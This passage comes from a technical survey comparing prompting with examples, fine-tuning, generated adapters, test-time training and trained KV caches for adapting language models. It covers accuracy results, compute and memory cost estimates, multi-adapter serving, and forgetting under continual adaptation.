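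However, T0 had already trained on a large mixture of other labelled tasks. It scored 66.9% without any examples, as much as GPT-3 scored with them. The comparison therefore partly reflects the two models' different priors. Testing both methods on T0 could not show how much data each needs either, because T0 did worse with examples in its prompt than without.

GPT-3's prompt was limited to about 2,000 tokens, too few for hundreds of examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 8,192 examples. With 997 sentence pairs instead of one, its translations from English improved by 15.3% for Bemba and 4.5% for Kurdish. On a test of planning deliveries by truck and plane, a newer version's score rose from 42% to 62% with more examples. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that prompting with many examples performs comparably to fine-tuning.

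More examples did not always help. Accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at about 125 worked solutions. On one collection of news summaries, scores fell after 50 examples, and the model occasionally invented dates and times, although the example summaries contained none.

The examples don't always need answers, either. On the mathematics test, prompts with only the problems worked as well as prompts that also included human-written solutions, or better, probably because the model had learned the mathematics in pretraining. Agarwal and colleagues also had the model write its own solutions and kept those with the correct final answer. On eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks on which language models did poorly in 2022, prompts with these solutions averaged 83%, compared with 72.1% for a standard prompt with three human-written ones. This method reduces the need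 for human explanations, but someone still has to supply the correct final answers.

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. In the version with the longest context, going from 10 to 1,000 examples in the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five classification datasets. Prompting generally beat LoRA fine-tuning when examples were few, and on most datasets LoRA never matched it. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the prompt. On the dataset with the most labels, 151 kinds of user request, neither form of fine-tuning beat prompting at the same number of examples.

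Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the model mostly looks up similar examples rather than combining them all into a rule. Accuracy hardly changed when they let each example attend only to nearby ones and only the query attend to all of them. On a set of banking questions, picking the examples most similar to each query raised accuracy over random selection by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt but by only 4.9 points with 1,500, presumably because a large random selection already contains something similar. Looking up similar examples would also explain why long prompts help so much when there are 151 labels, since a prompt with 50 examples cannot show every label.

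Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) measured the crossover most clearly, in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. They tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, most with 150 examples available for training. They compared prompting, fine-tuning, and a combination that fine-tunes the model on prompts containing examples and keeps examples in the prompt afterwards.

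| Parameters | Examples available | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 30 | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 billion | 150 | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| 9 billion | 30 | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| 9 billion | 150 | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| 27 billion | 30 | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| 27 billion | 150 | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

At every model size, fine-tuning overtook prompting somewhere between 30 and 150 examples. Prompting barely improved with more examples. Combining the two methods worked best throughout, and with 30 examples the 9-billion-parameter model beat prompting on a model three times its size.

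The results behind these averages vary widely by task. In one further test, the model had to track whether the number of ones in a string of 20 digits was even or odd. The largest Gemma got every string right after fine-tuning on about 100 examples, but got barely 2% right with 300 examples in its prompt. Adding fine-tuning to prompting helped only slightly with translation from English into Kurdish, and it did some harm to translation into English. Bornschein and colleagues suggest that the models mainly use translation skills from pretraining, which a few hundred sentences can't improve much.

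Fine-tuning also needs data for choosing settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the training examples, and many comparisons omit this data. Bornschein and colleagues avoided a separate validation set by testing the model on each example before training on it. When they instead used the same settings for every task, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy with 150 examples fell from 69.7% to 60.2% with fine-tuning alone, but by only one point when they combined fine-tuning with in-context learning.

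Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, made up languages of symbol strings that follow an artificial grammar, to remove the influence of pretraining. They measured how well a model's probabilities separated valid strings from strings with a single error. Fine-tuning did better than prompting in most of the 18 open models tested, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and the gap grew with the number of examples. All the models became nearly perfect after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, results ranged from good to little better than chance. In a closer test of one model, prompting did worst when the language used symbols that had barely appeared in pretraining. This fits the calculation above, since prompting loses its early advantage if pretraining supplied no useful prior.

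The first few examples can matter far more than later ones. In Kumar's tool-use experiments, five examples raised a small model's success at database queries from 24% to 64%, but added only four points for system commands, probably because the model already knew these from pretraining. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which three examples in the prompt matched tuning on 5,000. Performance with prompt examples dropped sharply beyond 900, while tuning kept improving with more data.

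Newer models may make better use of long prompts, at least for translation. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 kept improving up to 1,000 examples. For translation from English into languages with little available text, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised Gemini's scores by 2.0 to 18.1 points, depending on the language. All the models in these comparisons are older or much smaller than the best models of late 2026, so the exact crossover points may be different for those models.

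The number of examples a model processes can also differ from the number someone has to collect. Zeldes (2026), in *Closing the Context Gap*, gave TabPFN-3 and a similar tabular model only a tenth of the labelled rows, then applied a small correction to their last-layer activations. The corrected models did as well as uncorrected ones with two to four times as many rows. But fitting the correction requires running the model once on the full table, so someone still has to collect all the rows.

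### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

The number of examples is a poor guide to what a model can infer from them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put a set of invented facts in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on them. They then asked it multiple-choice questions whose answers followed from the facts but were not stated in them.

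Some of the facts were about imaginary celebrities, such as the director of a film that does not exist. The training text for these celebrities always gave the name before the description. After fine-tuning, the model almost never picked the right name for a description. It scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names because it chose other celebrities, whose names had followed descriptions in training. With the same text in its prompt, it was nearly always right.

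Prompting also did much better than fine-tuning on syllogisms, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Its lead was smaller on 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of 110 categories. Fine-tuning by itself let the model reverse some of these facts, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. When the articles gave only the larger group a category belonged to, putting them in the prompt barely helped.

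Lampinen and colleagues propose to have the model draw the inferences before fine-tuning:

1. Give the model one sentence at a time and ask it to rephrase and reverse it.
2. Give it the whole training set, followed by one document, and ask what follows from that document in light of the others.
3. Fine-tune the model on the original text together with everything it wrote.

Fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked about as well as prompting did for the celebrities, and often better for the hierarchy. The user doesn't have to find any new facts, because the original text already implied the reversed statements. But the model could use those statements after fine-tuning only if the training text included them explicitly. The method is closely related to context distillation.

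These experiments used one model, and the nonsense words may have made the prompts harder to use. On the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, because longer prompts caused interference, so the comparison if anything understates the advantage of prompting. The results are consistent with those of Ghosh and colleagues, who mainly tested models on more strings from the same grammar, which fine-tuning handles well. Lampinen and colleagues tested them on statements in a form that the training text lacked. When Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar between training and testing, fine-tuning no longer outperformed prompting, and both methods did well only on the most similar grammar.

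### Making practice tasks from a few examples

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, use the same few examples twice, first for gradient steps and then in the prompt. For each new task, their method works as follows:

1. Remove one example and treat it as a query, with the remaining examples as its prompt. Repeat this for every example and with the examples in different orders.
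2. If the task allows it, add altered copies. For ARC, the grid puzzles on which Howell's hypernetwork failed, the copies have flipped, rotated or recoloured grids, and each puzzle yields up to 250 practice problems.
3. Train a fresh LoRA adapter on the practice problems for a small number of gradient steps. The loss counts errors on the examples in the prompt as well as on the removed one.
4. Put all the original examples in the prompt and answer the real query with the adapter in place.

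For ARC, the model also answers several altered versions of the puzzle, reverses the alterations in its answers and chooses the final answer by vote. The gradient steps resemble MAML's inner loop without the outer loop, because no earlier training prepared the starting weights for them.

On ARC's public validation puzzles, the method raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 18.3% to 47.1%. Part of the gain came from the vote. Combined with a stronger starting model and a system that writes programs, the method scored about 62%, compared with 60.2% for the average person. The same combination scored 47.5% on hidden puzzles. A few examples per puzzle were enough only because the developers had first fine-tuned the model on many artificial puzzles.

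The experiment on BIG-Bench Hard required no such preparation. It used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and ten examples for each of 27 tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 40.9% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5% |
| Test-time training on separate input-output pairs | 51.5% |
| Full method | 57.8% |
| Without reordering the examples | 55.7% |
| Loss on the removed example only | 54.4% |
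| Loss on the inputs as well as the outputs | 55.9% |

Training on separate pairs improved on prompting by only one point, so most of the gain comes from training in the format of the final prompt. This agrees with Bornschein and colleagues, whose combined method also trains on prompts with examples. Results varied widely between tasks. The largest gains in accuracy, 20 to 50 points, were on matching brackets and a few other tasks, while accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

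Akyürek and colleagues ran similar tests on 80 ARC puzzles with a smaller model. Compared with the full method, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles without the altered copies, 38% fewer when trained on separate pairs, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, sharing one adapter among the tasks improved the average score. The researchers suggest that those tasks are easy to tell apart by their instructions and that training on one often helps with others, while ARC puzzles look alike but require conflicting changes to a shared adapter.

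Much stronger systems have since overtaken these ARC results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in a standard set-up that let the model carry notes forward (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special set-up (Faisal, 2026).

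A system no longer needs gradient steps on the test task to score well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. Its agents try short sequences of moves, write down which rules they have confirmed or ruled out, and read these notes later. The underlying language model has 176 billion parameters, and one of the selected submissions used weights from additional reinforcement learning, so the system can learn a new game from little data partly because of the extensive training done beforehand.

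## What does each method cost to train, adapt and run?

Training done beforehand also has to pay for itself, and whether it does depends on how many tasks and queries come afterwards. The cost of one task is

cost = M/T + A + Qq

M is the cost of meta-training, and T is the number of tasks the system handles before it is replaced. A is the cost of adapting to one task, Q is the number of queries per task, and q is the cost of answering each query. Amortisation moves cost from A and q to M, so it saves money only when T or Q is large.

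### A 10,000-token document and an 8-billion-parameter model

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to work through by hand. Its published configuration has 8.03 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each token's vector has 4,096 numbers, which the MLP widens to 14,336. Each layer has 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, and each key and each value has 128 numbers.

A token that passes through the model needs about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Reading a 10,000-token document therefore takes

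R = 2 × 8.03 billion × 10,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations

This shortcut leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention and counts embedding tables, which take almost no computation, but the two errors nearly cancel. A gradient step also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so one step over the whole document takes about 3R. If only an adapter is changing, the software can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, and the step takes about 2R.

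The KV cache holds a key and a value for 8 heads in 32 layers, at two bytes per number:

2 × 8 × 128 × 32 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

The document's cache therefore takes 1.3 gigabytes. A rank-8 LoRA adapter on the last MLP matrix of every layer has 8 × (14,336 + 4,096) × 32 = 4.7 million numbers and takes 9.4 megabytes, as much as the cache for 72 tokens. If a hypernetwork splits the document into ten chunks and joins their adapters, as Doc-to-LoRA does with long texts, the rank rises to 80 and the size to 94 megabytes.

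With the document in the cache, the model also has to compare each new token with 10,000 keys and combine 10,000 values in every head and layer. This adds 4 × 4,096 × 10,000 × 32 = 5.2 billion operations to the 16 billion the token needs anyway, an increase of about a third, compared with less than a thousandth for the adapter.

The table gives A and q in operations, for queries of 200 tokens, including the answer. It assumes that running the hypernetwork adds 50% to the computation needed to read the document.

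| Method | What M pays for | A | q | Stored per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, read again for each query | Nothing extra | 0 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | The text |
| Prompt with a reused cache | Nothing extra | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.3 × 10¹² | 1.3 GB |
| Hypernetwork | The weight generator | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹² | 9 MB |
| Five gradient steps on an adapter | The starting point | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹² | 9 MB |
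| Five gradient steps on all weights | The starting point | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹² | 16 GB |

In-context learning needs no extra meta-training because the language model already has the ability. MAML does need meta-training, including enough memory to store every inner step.

### When do generated weights become cheaper than a prompt?

Let G be the generator's own computation, m the number of tokens in a query and its answer, and a the extra attention per token. If the model has to read the document again for every query, generated weights are cheaper once

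Q > (M/T + R + G) / (R + ma)

With a reused cache, both methods read the document once, so R drops out:

Q > (M/T + G) / (ma)

In the example, ma is about 10¹² operations, less than a hundredth of R. Reusing the cache therefore removes nearly all of the computation that a hypernetwork is meant to save.

M makes the difference larger. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, training Doc-to-LoRA for Qwen3-4B took 13,000 GPU-hours. Assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU, that is 1.9 × 10²² operations, and an 8-billion-parameter model would probably need more. The next table shows the query at which the hypernetwork starts to use less total compute.

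| Documents handled over the generator's lifetime | Document read for every query | Cache reused |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training ignored | 2nd | 77th |
| 100 million | 3rd | 255th |
| 1 million | 118th | about 18,000th |
| 10,000 | about 11,600th | about 1.8 millionth |

A company with 10,000 internal manuals would thus never save as much computation as it had used, unless it had no way to keep a cache. The case for gradient steps is weaker still, because even with M ignored, five steps on an adapter use 9R more computation than filling a cache, and it takes about 1,400 queries to save that much.

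### Why memory changes the answer

To generate one token, a processor has to fetch all the model's weights from memory, about 16 gigabytes here, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The number of operations is therefore a poor guide to how long generation takes. Servers answer many requests together so that one fetch of the weights produces a token for each of them, but requests about different documents can't share a cache. If 32 users each ask about a different document, each step has to fetch 16 gigabytes of weights and 42 gigabytes of caches. Using adapters instead of caches reduces the total to about 16.4 gigabytes. Caches also limit how many documents a processor can serve at once, since one with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for at most 48 of them beside the model.

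Zhong and colleagues measured the difference on Qwen3-4B with 2,048-token documents. SnapKV keeps only the 256 cache entries that matter most to the current question, and LLMLingua-2 deletes less important words from the text. CLIK is their hypernetwork, and CLIK-B is a smaller version of it.

| Method | One-time work per document | Delay for another question | Stored per document | Tokens per second, 32 documents | Average F1 |
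|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text read again | none | 185 ms | the text | 5,200 | 50.4 |
| Cache reused | 182 ms | 3.7 ms | 288 MiB | 5,200 | 50.4 |
| SnapKV | 183 ms | 186 ms | 36 MiB | 9,000 | 39.4 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 25 ms | 46 ms | under 0.01 MiB | 8,100 | 32.9 |
| CLIK | 427 ms | 3.5 ms | 40.5 MiB | 8,300 | 30.0 |
| CLIK-B | 204 ms | 3.3 ms | 2.8 MiB | 8,900 | 26.4 |

These timings give a second estimate of the break-even point, which includes memory but leaves out meta-training. Generating CLIK's adapter takes 245 milliseconds longer than filling a cache. With 32-token answers, CLIK's higher throughput and slightly shorter delay save about 2.5 milliseconds per question, so it breaks even after about 98 questions. CLIK-B breaks even after eight. If the server keeps idle caches in ordinary memory and has to load one for each question, CLIK breaks even after about 32, because loading a cache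 takes 6.1 milliseconds and loading an adapter takes 0.9.

However, the methods differ in answer quality. SnapKV takes slightly less space than a CLIK adapter and scores nine points higher, but it has to process the document again for each new question. LLMLingua-2 also scores higher than CLIK and stores almost nothing. Given the current quality of generated adapters, shortening the text is a strong alternative for anyone who can accept a 46-millisecond delay.

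### What a cached prompt costs a customer

Commercial providers charge by the token and pass on part of the saving from reusing a cache. In 2025, Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input price for tokens read from a cache. Writing tokens to the cache cost 1.25 times the normal price for a five-minute cache and twice the normal price for a one-hour cache. With the five-minute cache, n uses of a prompt cost 1.25 + 0.1(n − 1) times as much as reading it once without a cache. The five-minute cache therefore saves money from the second use, and the one-hour cache from the third. But if uses are more than five minutes apart, the five-minute cache expires each time, and the customer pays 25% more for the prompt than without caching.

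At $3 per million input tokens, the 10,000-token document costs 3 cents per query without a cache and 0.3 cents with one. Caching therefore cuts the price by a factor of 10, but it cuts the computation by a factor of about 150 in the 8B example. Part of the difference presumably covers the memory that the cache occupies between queries. Google charged for this storage separately, by the hour.

These prices also give a rough idea of when a team might recover the cost of its own hypernetwork. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, 13,000 GPU-hours cost $39,000. The team would recover that after 1.3 million queries if it saved 3 cents per query, or after 13 million if it saved 0.3 cents. These estimates exclude the cost of running its own model.

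### Models with smaller caches

The cache in the example is four times smaller than if each attention head had its own keys and values. Newer designs shrink it further. Prior Labs gave TabPFN-3, its 2026 model for tables, a single set of keys and values for the queries to use, which made the cache eight times smaller. The cache for a million-row table now takes about 7 gigabytes for each of the eight predictors that the model averages by default. Some language models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025), use full attention in only one layer in four, while the other layers store a fixed-size summary.

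A trained network can also shrink the cache of an existing model. *Still* (O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network for each layer that takes in the full cache and outputs one 8 to 200 times smaller in a single forward pass. Still is in effect a hypernetwork that outputs keys and values instead of weights. For Qwen3-4B, it has about 50 million parameters, roughly 1% of the model's size, when it compresses a text to 128 entries. It is trained with the same kind of distillation loss as Doc-to-LoRA.

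Applied to the 8B example, these ideas would have the following effects, leaving out the small fixed-size summaries.

| Design | Stored for 10,000 tokens | Extra computation per new token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as published | 1.3 GB | 33% |
| One set of keys and values per layer | 160 MB | 33% |
| Full attention in one layer in four | 330 MB | 8% |
| Cache compacted 50 times | 26 MB | 0.7% |
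| Rank-8 adapter | 9 MB | 0.06% |

If only a quarter of the layers use full attention, an adapter breaks even with a reused cache at about the 305th query instead of the 77th, even without counting the computation used for meta-training. If the cache is compacted fiftyfold, an adapter can save almost no computation.

Compaction loses information too. With the cache of a 256,000-token text compressed a hundredfold, O'Neill and colleagues' model answered 40.7% of questions correctly, compared with 55% with the full cache and 22% with no text. That is 57% of the gain from having the text, by the measure used earlier for adapters. On the RULER benchmark, the Still method beat KV-Distill, which learns which original entries to keep, by 8 to 22 points in 16 of 18 settings. In the other two, with long texts and only 82 entries left, the difference was within the noise.

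### Cartridges: training a cache offline

Gradient steps can also shrink a cache. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) freeze the language model and train the keys and values directly. They start with a short cache holding the keys and values for a document's first tokens, then adjust them by context distillation.

The cache's usefulness depends heavily on what it is trained on. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained it to predict the document's own text, it memorised the text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model answered other kinds of question badly. Their solution, self-study, trains the cache on conversations the model holds with itself about short pieces of the document. Each conversation starts from one of five kinds of general request, such as summarising the information or suggesting uses for it.

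In tests, the trained caches matched ordinary prompting with 38.6 times less memory and processed 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The gains were this large because the documents were long. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache of a 120,000-token text takes almost 16 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte processor can hold only four. Increasing the context from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by a factor of 77.

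Adaptation takes a lot of compute. Training one cache for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about half an hour on eight H100 processors, or four GPU-hours, which is roughly the compute needed to process a 100,000-token document 1,400 times. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest doing this at night, when processors are idle. Training a cache makes sense for a codebase or a company report that many people ask about, but not for a document that someone opens once.

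They also compared a trained cache with a LoRA adapter trained on the same material. When both were about 0.6 gigabytes, the cache scored 4.5 points higher at translating from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, as measured by letter overlap with a reference translation. The difference was larger on unrelated knowledge. As the adapters grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, while with caches of similar sizes it fell only to 54.3%. Hypernetworks generate far smaller adapters than these, which may do less damage.

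How far a cache can shrink depends on the document. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained one cache per document for Qwen3-8B and gave the model the right cache for each question.

| Documents | No document | Full text | 2 times smaller | 20 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
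| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Financial reports with tables | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |

The financial questions require calculations with exact figures from tables, and a small cache can't hold all of them.

The two groups got different results when they combined separately trained caches. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined caches for two company reports and got better answers than from either cache alone. Hardalov and colleagues loaded the caches of 20 patients at once, and accuracy fell from 73.6% to 26.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The results may differ because two caches interfere with each other less than twenty do. Training the caches together raised accuracy with all 20 loaded to 77.8%, but then a company can no longer train each document's cache separately, whenever it likes.

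Loading only the relevant caches uses fewer tokens. When a search system chose the caches, the model answered 75.4% of the patient questions correctly with 2,673 tokens of cache. Ordinary retrieval, which puts passages of text in the prompt, needed 9,860 tokens for the same accuracy.

### Serving many adapters from one machine

A trained cache runs on ordinary serving software, because the server handles it like any other stored prompt. Adapters are harder to serve. The simplest method is to merge the adapter into the model's weights, which adds no computation per token. But the model can then serve only that adapter, so requests for different adapters can't share a batch.

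Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, keep the two parts separate. For an input x, with their notation for the two thin matrices, a layer computes

x(W + AB) = xW + xAB

The server works as follows:

1. It keeps all the adapters in ordinary memory and copies to the processor only those that the current batch needs. While one batch runs, it looks at the waiting requests and starts loading the next adapters.
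2. It computes xW, the expensive part, for the whole batch at once.
3. Special routines compute xAB for each request with its own adapter and add the result.
4. Adapters and KV caches share one pool of memory, divided into pages of one vector each. A rank-8 matrix takes eight pages and an eight-token cache entry takes the same, so either can reuse the space the other leaves.

S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, running a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on one A100 processor. With a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter, the processor handled 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory long before reaching 100. Merging was faster only with a single adapter.

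The small drop at 2,000 adapters is possible because most are idle at any moment. The slowdown is much larger when many are active together. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this using vLLM, a widely used serving system, to generate text for 256 requests at once. Increasing the number of different adapters from 8 to 128 raised the time per token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for a three-billion-parameter model and from 35.7 to 80.0 for a seven-billion-parameter one. Much of this slowdown is avoidable, because the software reserves enough processor blocks for each adapter to serve the entire batch. An adapter with ten requests gets sixteen blocks when it needs only one. When the software reserved only as many blocks per adapter as the busiest one needed, the adapter calculations took about 28% less time.

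Li and colleagues also switch the adapter off partway through an answer and let the model finish without it. Together, the two changes raised the number of requests served per second by up to three times and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on average. On medical questions, a three-billion-parameter model could skip 92% of the adapter steps and lose only 0.6 points, but on school mathematics stopping early reduced accuracy more. Li and colleagues tested adapters for whole tasks, but an adapter that holds the facts of a document might have to stay on until the model has stated them.

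Batching adapters of different sizes can also slow responses from the smaller ones. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that sharing a batch with rank-128 adapters made the slowest responses for rank-8 adapters take 84% longer. A hypernetwork that always generates adapters of the same rank avoids this, but one that adds ranks for every chunk of a long document does not. CLIK-B's shared A matrices also help, because the server can multiply by them once for the whole batch.

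Adapters can also increase the memory needed for instructions that all users share. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, points out that a cache computed with one adapter is generally invalid with another, because the adapter changes the vectors from which later layers compute their keys and values. Suppose every request in the 8B example starts with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. All users can share one cache of those instructions if the documents are in the prompt, but with adapters each document needs its own 262-megabyte cache, almost 30 times the size of the adapter.

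Published speedups are a poor guide to choosing a serving system. Kliukovkin examined 62 of them and found that the baseline called "vLLM" referred to at least five different setups, including merged copies of the model and the plain model with no adapters. Reported gains over it ranged from a few percent to 57.9 times. The median main experiment used only 20 adapters, and Kliukovkin found no public record of real language-model requests that shows which adapter each request used. Demand is probably very uneven, since 1% of 7,051 public adapters accounted for 30% of the downloads. Uneven demand helps a server that keeps popular adapters loaded.

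### Who pays for meta-training?

With in-context learning, the model's provider pays. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens of artificial tables, and its users pay only to run it. Running it still takes suitable hardware. In Johnson and colleagues' tests of an earlier version, predicting 5,000 values from 1,600 labelled rows took about 5 seconds on a graphics processor and about two minutes on an ordinary one. Their formula for the cost, which is proportional to

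N(N + K)

for N labelled rows and K queries, splits in the same way as the general one. The N² part is adaptation, which a cache pays for once, and each query then adds N.

For language models, the team that wants to use a hypernetwork usually bears M. Training one requires access to the model's weights, so the team can't do it for a model it reaches only through a provider's interface. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, CLIK took 25.5 days on 64 processors and CLIK-B took 6.7 days, or 10,300 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $117,000 and $31,000. The method Still needs much less computation, with 1,500 training steps on eight processors. A team that changes its base model has to train a new hypernetwork. The test-time training method TTT-E2E adds its extra computation to pretraining, which only the provider can do.

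Cartridges need no meta-training, so they take less compute for small collections of documents. At four GPU-hours each, 3,250 cartridges take as much compute as 13,000 GPU-hours of meta-training, although the four-hour and 13,000-hour figures come from different models and documents of different lengths.

Prompts take the least compute to move to a new model. At the rate assumed above, recomputing the caches for a million 10,000-token documents would take about 110 GPU-hours. Training a new hypernetwork would take 13,000 GPU-hours or more, and generating a million new adapters with it would take about another 170.

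## What changes when a deployed system must keep adapting?

A deployed assistant rarely adapts just once. It might have to absorb a user's correction today, a new policy next week and a revised manual next month.

As a deployed system keeps adapting, what accumulates depends on the method. In-context learning accumulates text, either in the prompt or in a store that software uses to fill the prompt. A hypernetwork produces an adapter for each document or skill, so the number of adapters grows. Gradient steps can accumulate in a single set of weights, which stays the same size but drifts from the version the developers tested. Standard MAML avoids this drift by starting every task from the same weights, but it then produces a separate set of adapted weights to store for each task.

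The one-weight example shows the effect on an old task. The system has adapted to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line of slope 2. A second task then arrives with the points (1, 0) and (2, 0), which lie on a line of slope 0. The table gives the prediction for a query at x = 3 from the first task, where the correct answer is 6.

| How the system keeps the two tasks | Before the second task | After it |
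|---|---|---|
| All points in one prompt, with no task labels | 5.5 | 3 |
| Separate generated weights for each task | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Two gradient steps per task, continuing from the last weights | 5.25 | 1.3 |

An in-context learner that treats all four points as one task fits a compromise slope of (1 + 10) / (1 + 10) = 1. Continued gradient steps favour whichever task came last. Separate weights for each task preserve what was learned, provided the system picks the right weights for each query.

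### Interference inside a prompt

More examples don't fix the compromise. With a thousand points from each task, the best common slope is still about 1. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) proves more generally that a longer context reduces interference from random variation but not from differences between the tasks' averages, so some forgetting remains at any length. The old examples are still in the prompt, but they have less influence on the answer. Forgetting is worst when later tasks are statistically similar to earlier ones, and it depends on the order of the tasks. Real language models can often separate tasks by their headings or instructions, which the four bare points lack.

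Long prompts cause other problems. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that the language models of the time used facts near the start or end of a long prompt more reliably than facts in the middle. Adding examples can also lower scores, as Agarwal and colleagues found with news summaries.

Text can also lose old lessons when software keeps rewriting it. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a bank of written skills that an agent system revises after feedback from real use. Over four rounds of revision, the share of earlier cases that the agent solved in at least one of several attempts fell from 0.857 to 0.7. The share stayed near 0.84 when the system kept the solved cases and tested each proposed revision against them.

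### Forgetting under repeated gradient updates

Gradient updates can erase much of what a model learned earlier. In an experiment on code with a Mistral language model, *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) found that fine-tuning on new material cut accuracy on the old material from 100% to 5.43%. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, kept it at 97.83% without hurting accuracy on the new material. But on a stricter test, accuracy on the old material fell to 73.96% even with replay.

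Forgetting is much milder when the new data resembles the old. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six language models further on web text from after their original cutoff dates. Accuracy on questions about the period before the cutoff rose in five of the six. New web pages overlap heavily with old ones, so they probably act as a kind of replay. One company's support tickets would overlap much less with the original training data.

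In Cheng's experiment with handwritten digits, a hypernetwork classified 98.8% of all the images correctly and forgot nothing, but it had trained on all five tasks jointly, so it never had to learn from a stream. After training on the tasks in sequence, an ordinary network reached 18.7%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 18.9%, and replay reached 85.9%. Cheng also proves that a system with a fixed number of weights must eventually forget if it learns only from the newest data and independent tasks keep arriving, because the weights can hold only a limited amount of information. The same limit would apply to a hypernetwork that had to keep training on new kinds of task.

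### Adding generated adapters together

Separate adapters prevent this kind of forgetting, but some questions need several documents at once. Doc-to-LoRA can join adapters, though the rank grows with each one it adds. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to fit several documents into one adapter of fixed size.

They first measured the cosine similarity between adapters for different passages, which is 1 if two adapters change the model in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. It averaged 0.144 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.888 for SHINE, compared with at most 0.025 for adapters trained by gradient steps on the same passages.

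To see why this matters, suppose each adapter consists of a part c that all documents share and a part sᵢ that belongs to one document. Then

sum of N adapters = Nc + (s₁ + … + s_N)

average of N adapters = c + (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

Adding N adapters makes the part they share N times too strong, while averaging them makes the part specific to each document N times too weak. Ten equal-sized adapters as similar as SHINE's add up to a change about 9.5 times as large as one adapter's, compared with 3.2 times for ten unrelated adapters.

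Latent Merger combines the documents at an earlier stage, before the hypernetwork has produced any weights:

1. The frozen hypernetwork turns each document into a set of internal vectors, called latents.
2. A small trained network averages the latents and adds a correction that depends on all the documents together.
3. The hypernetwork's last stage decodes the result into a single adapter.

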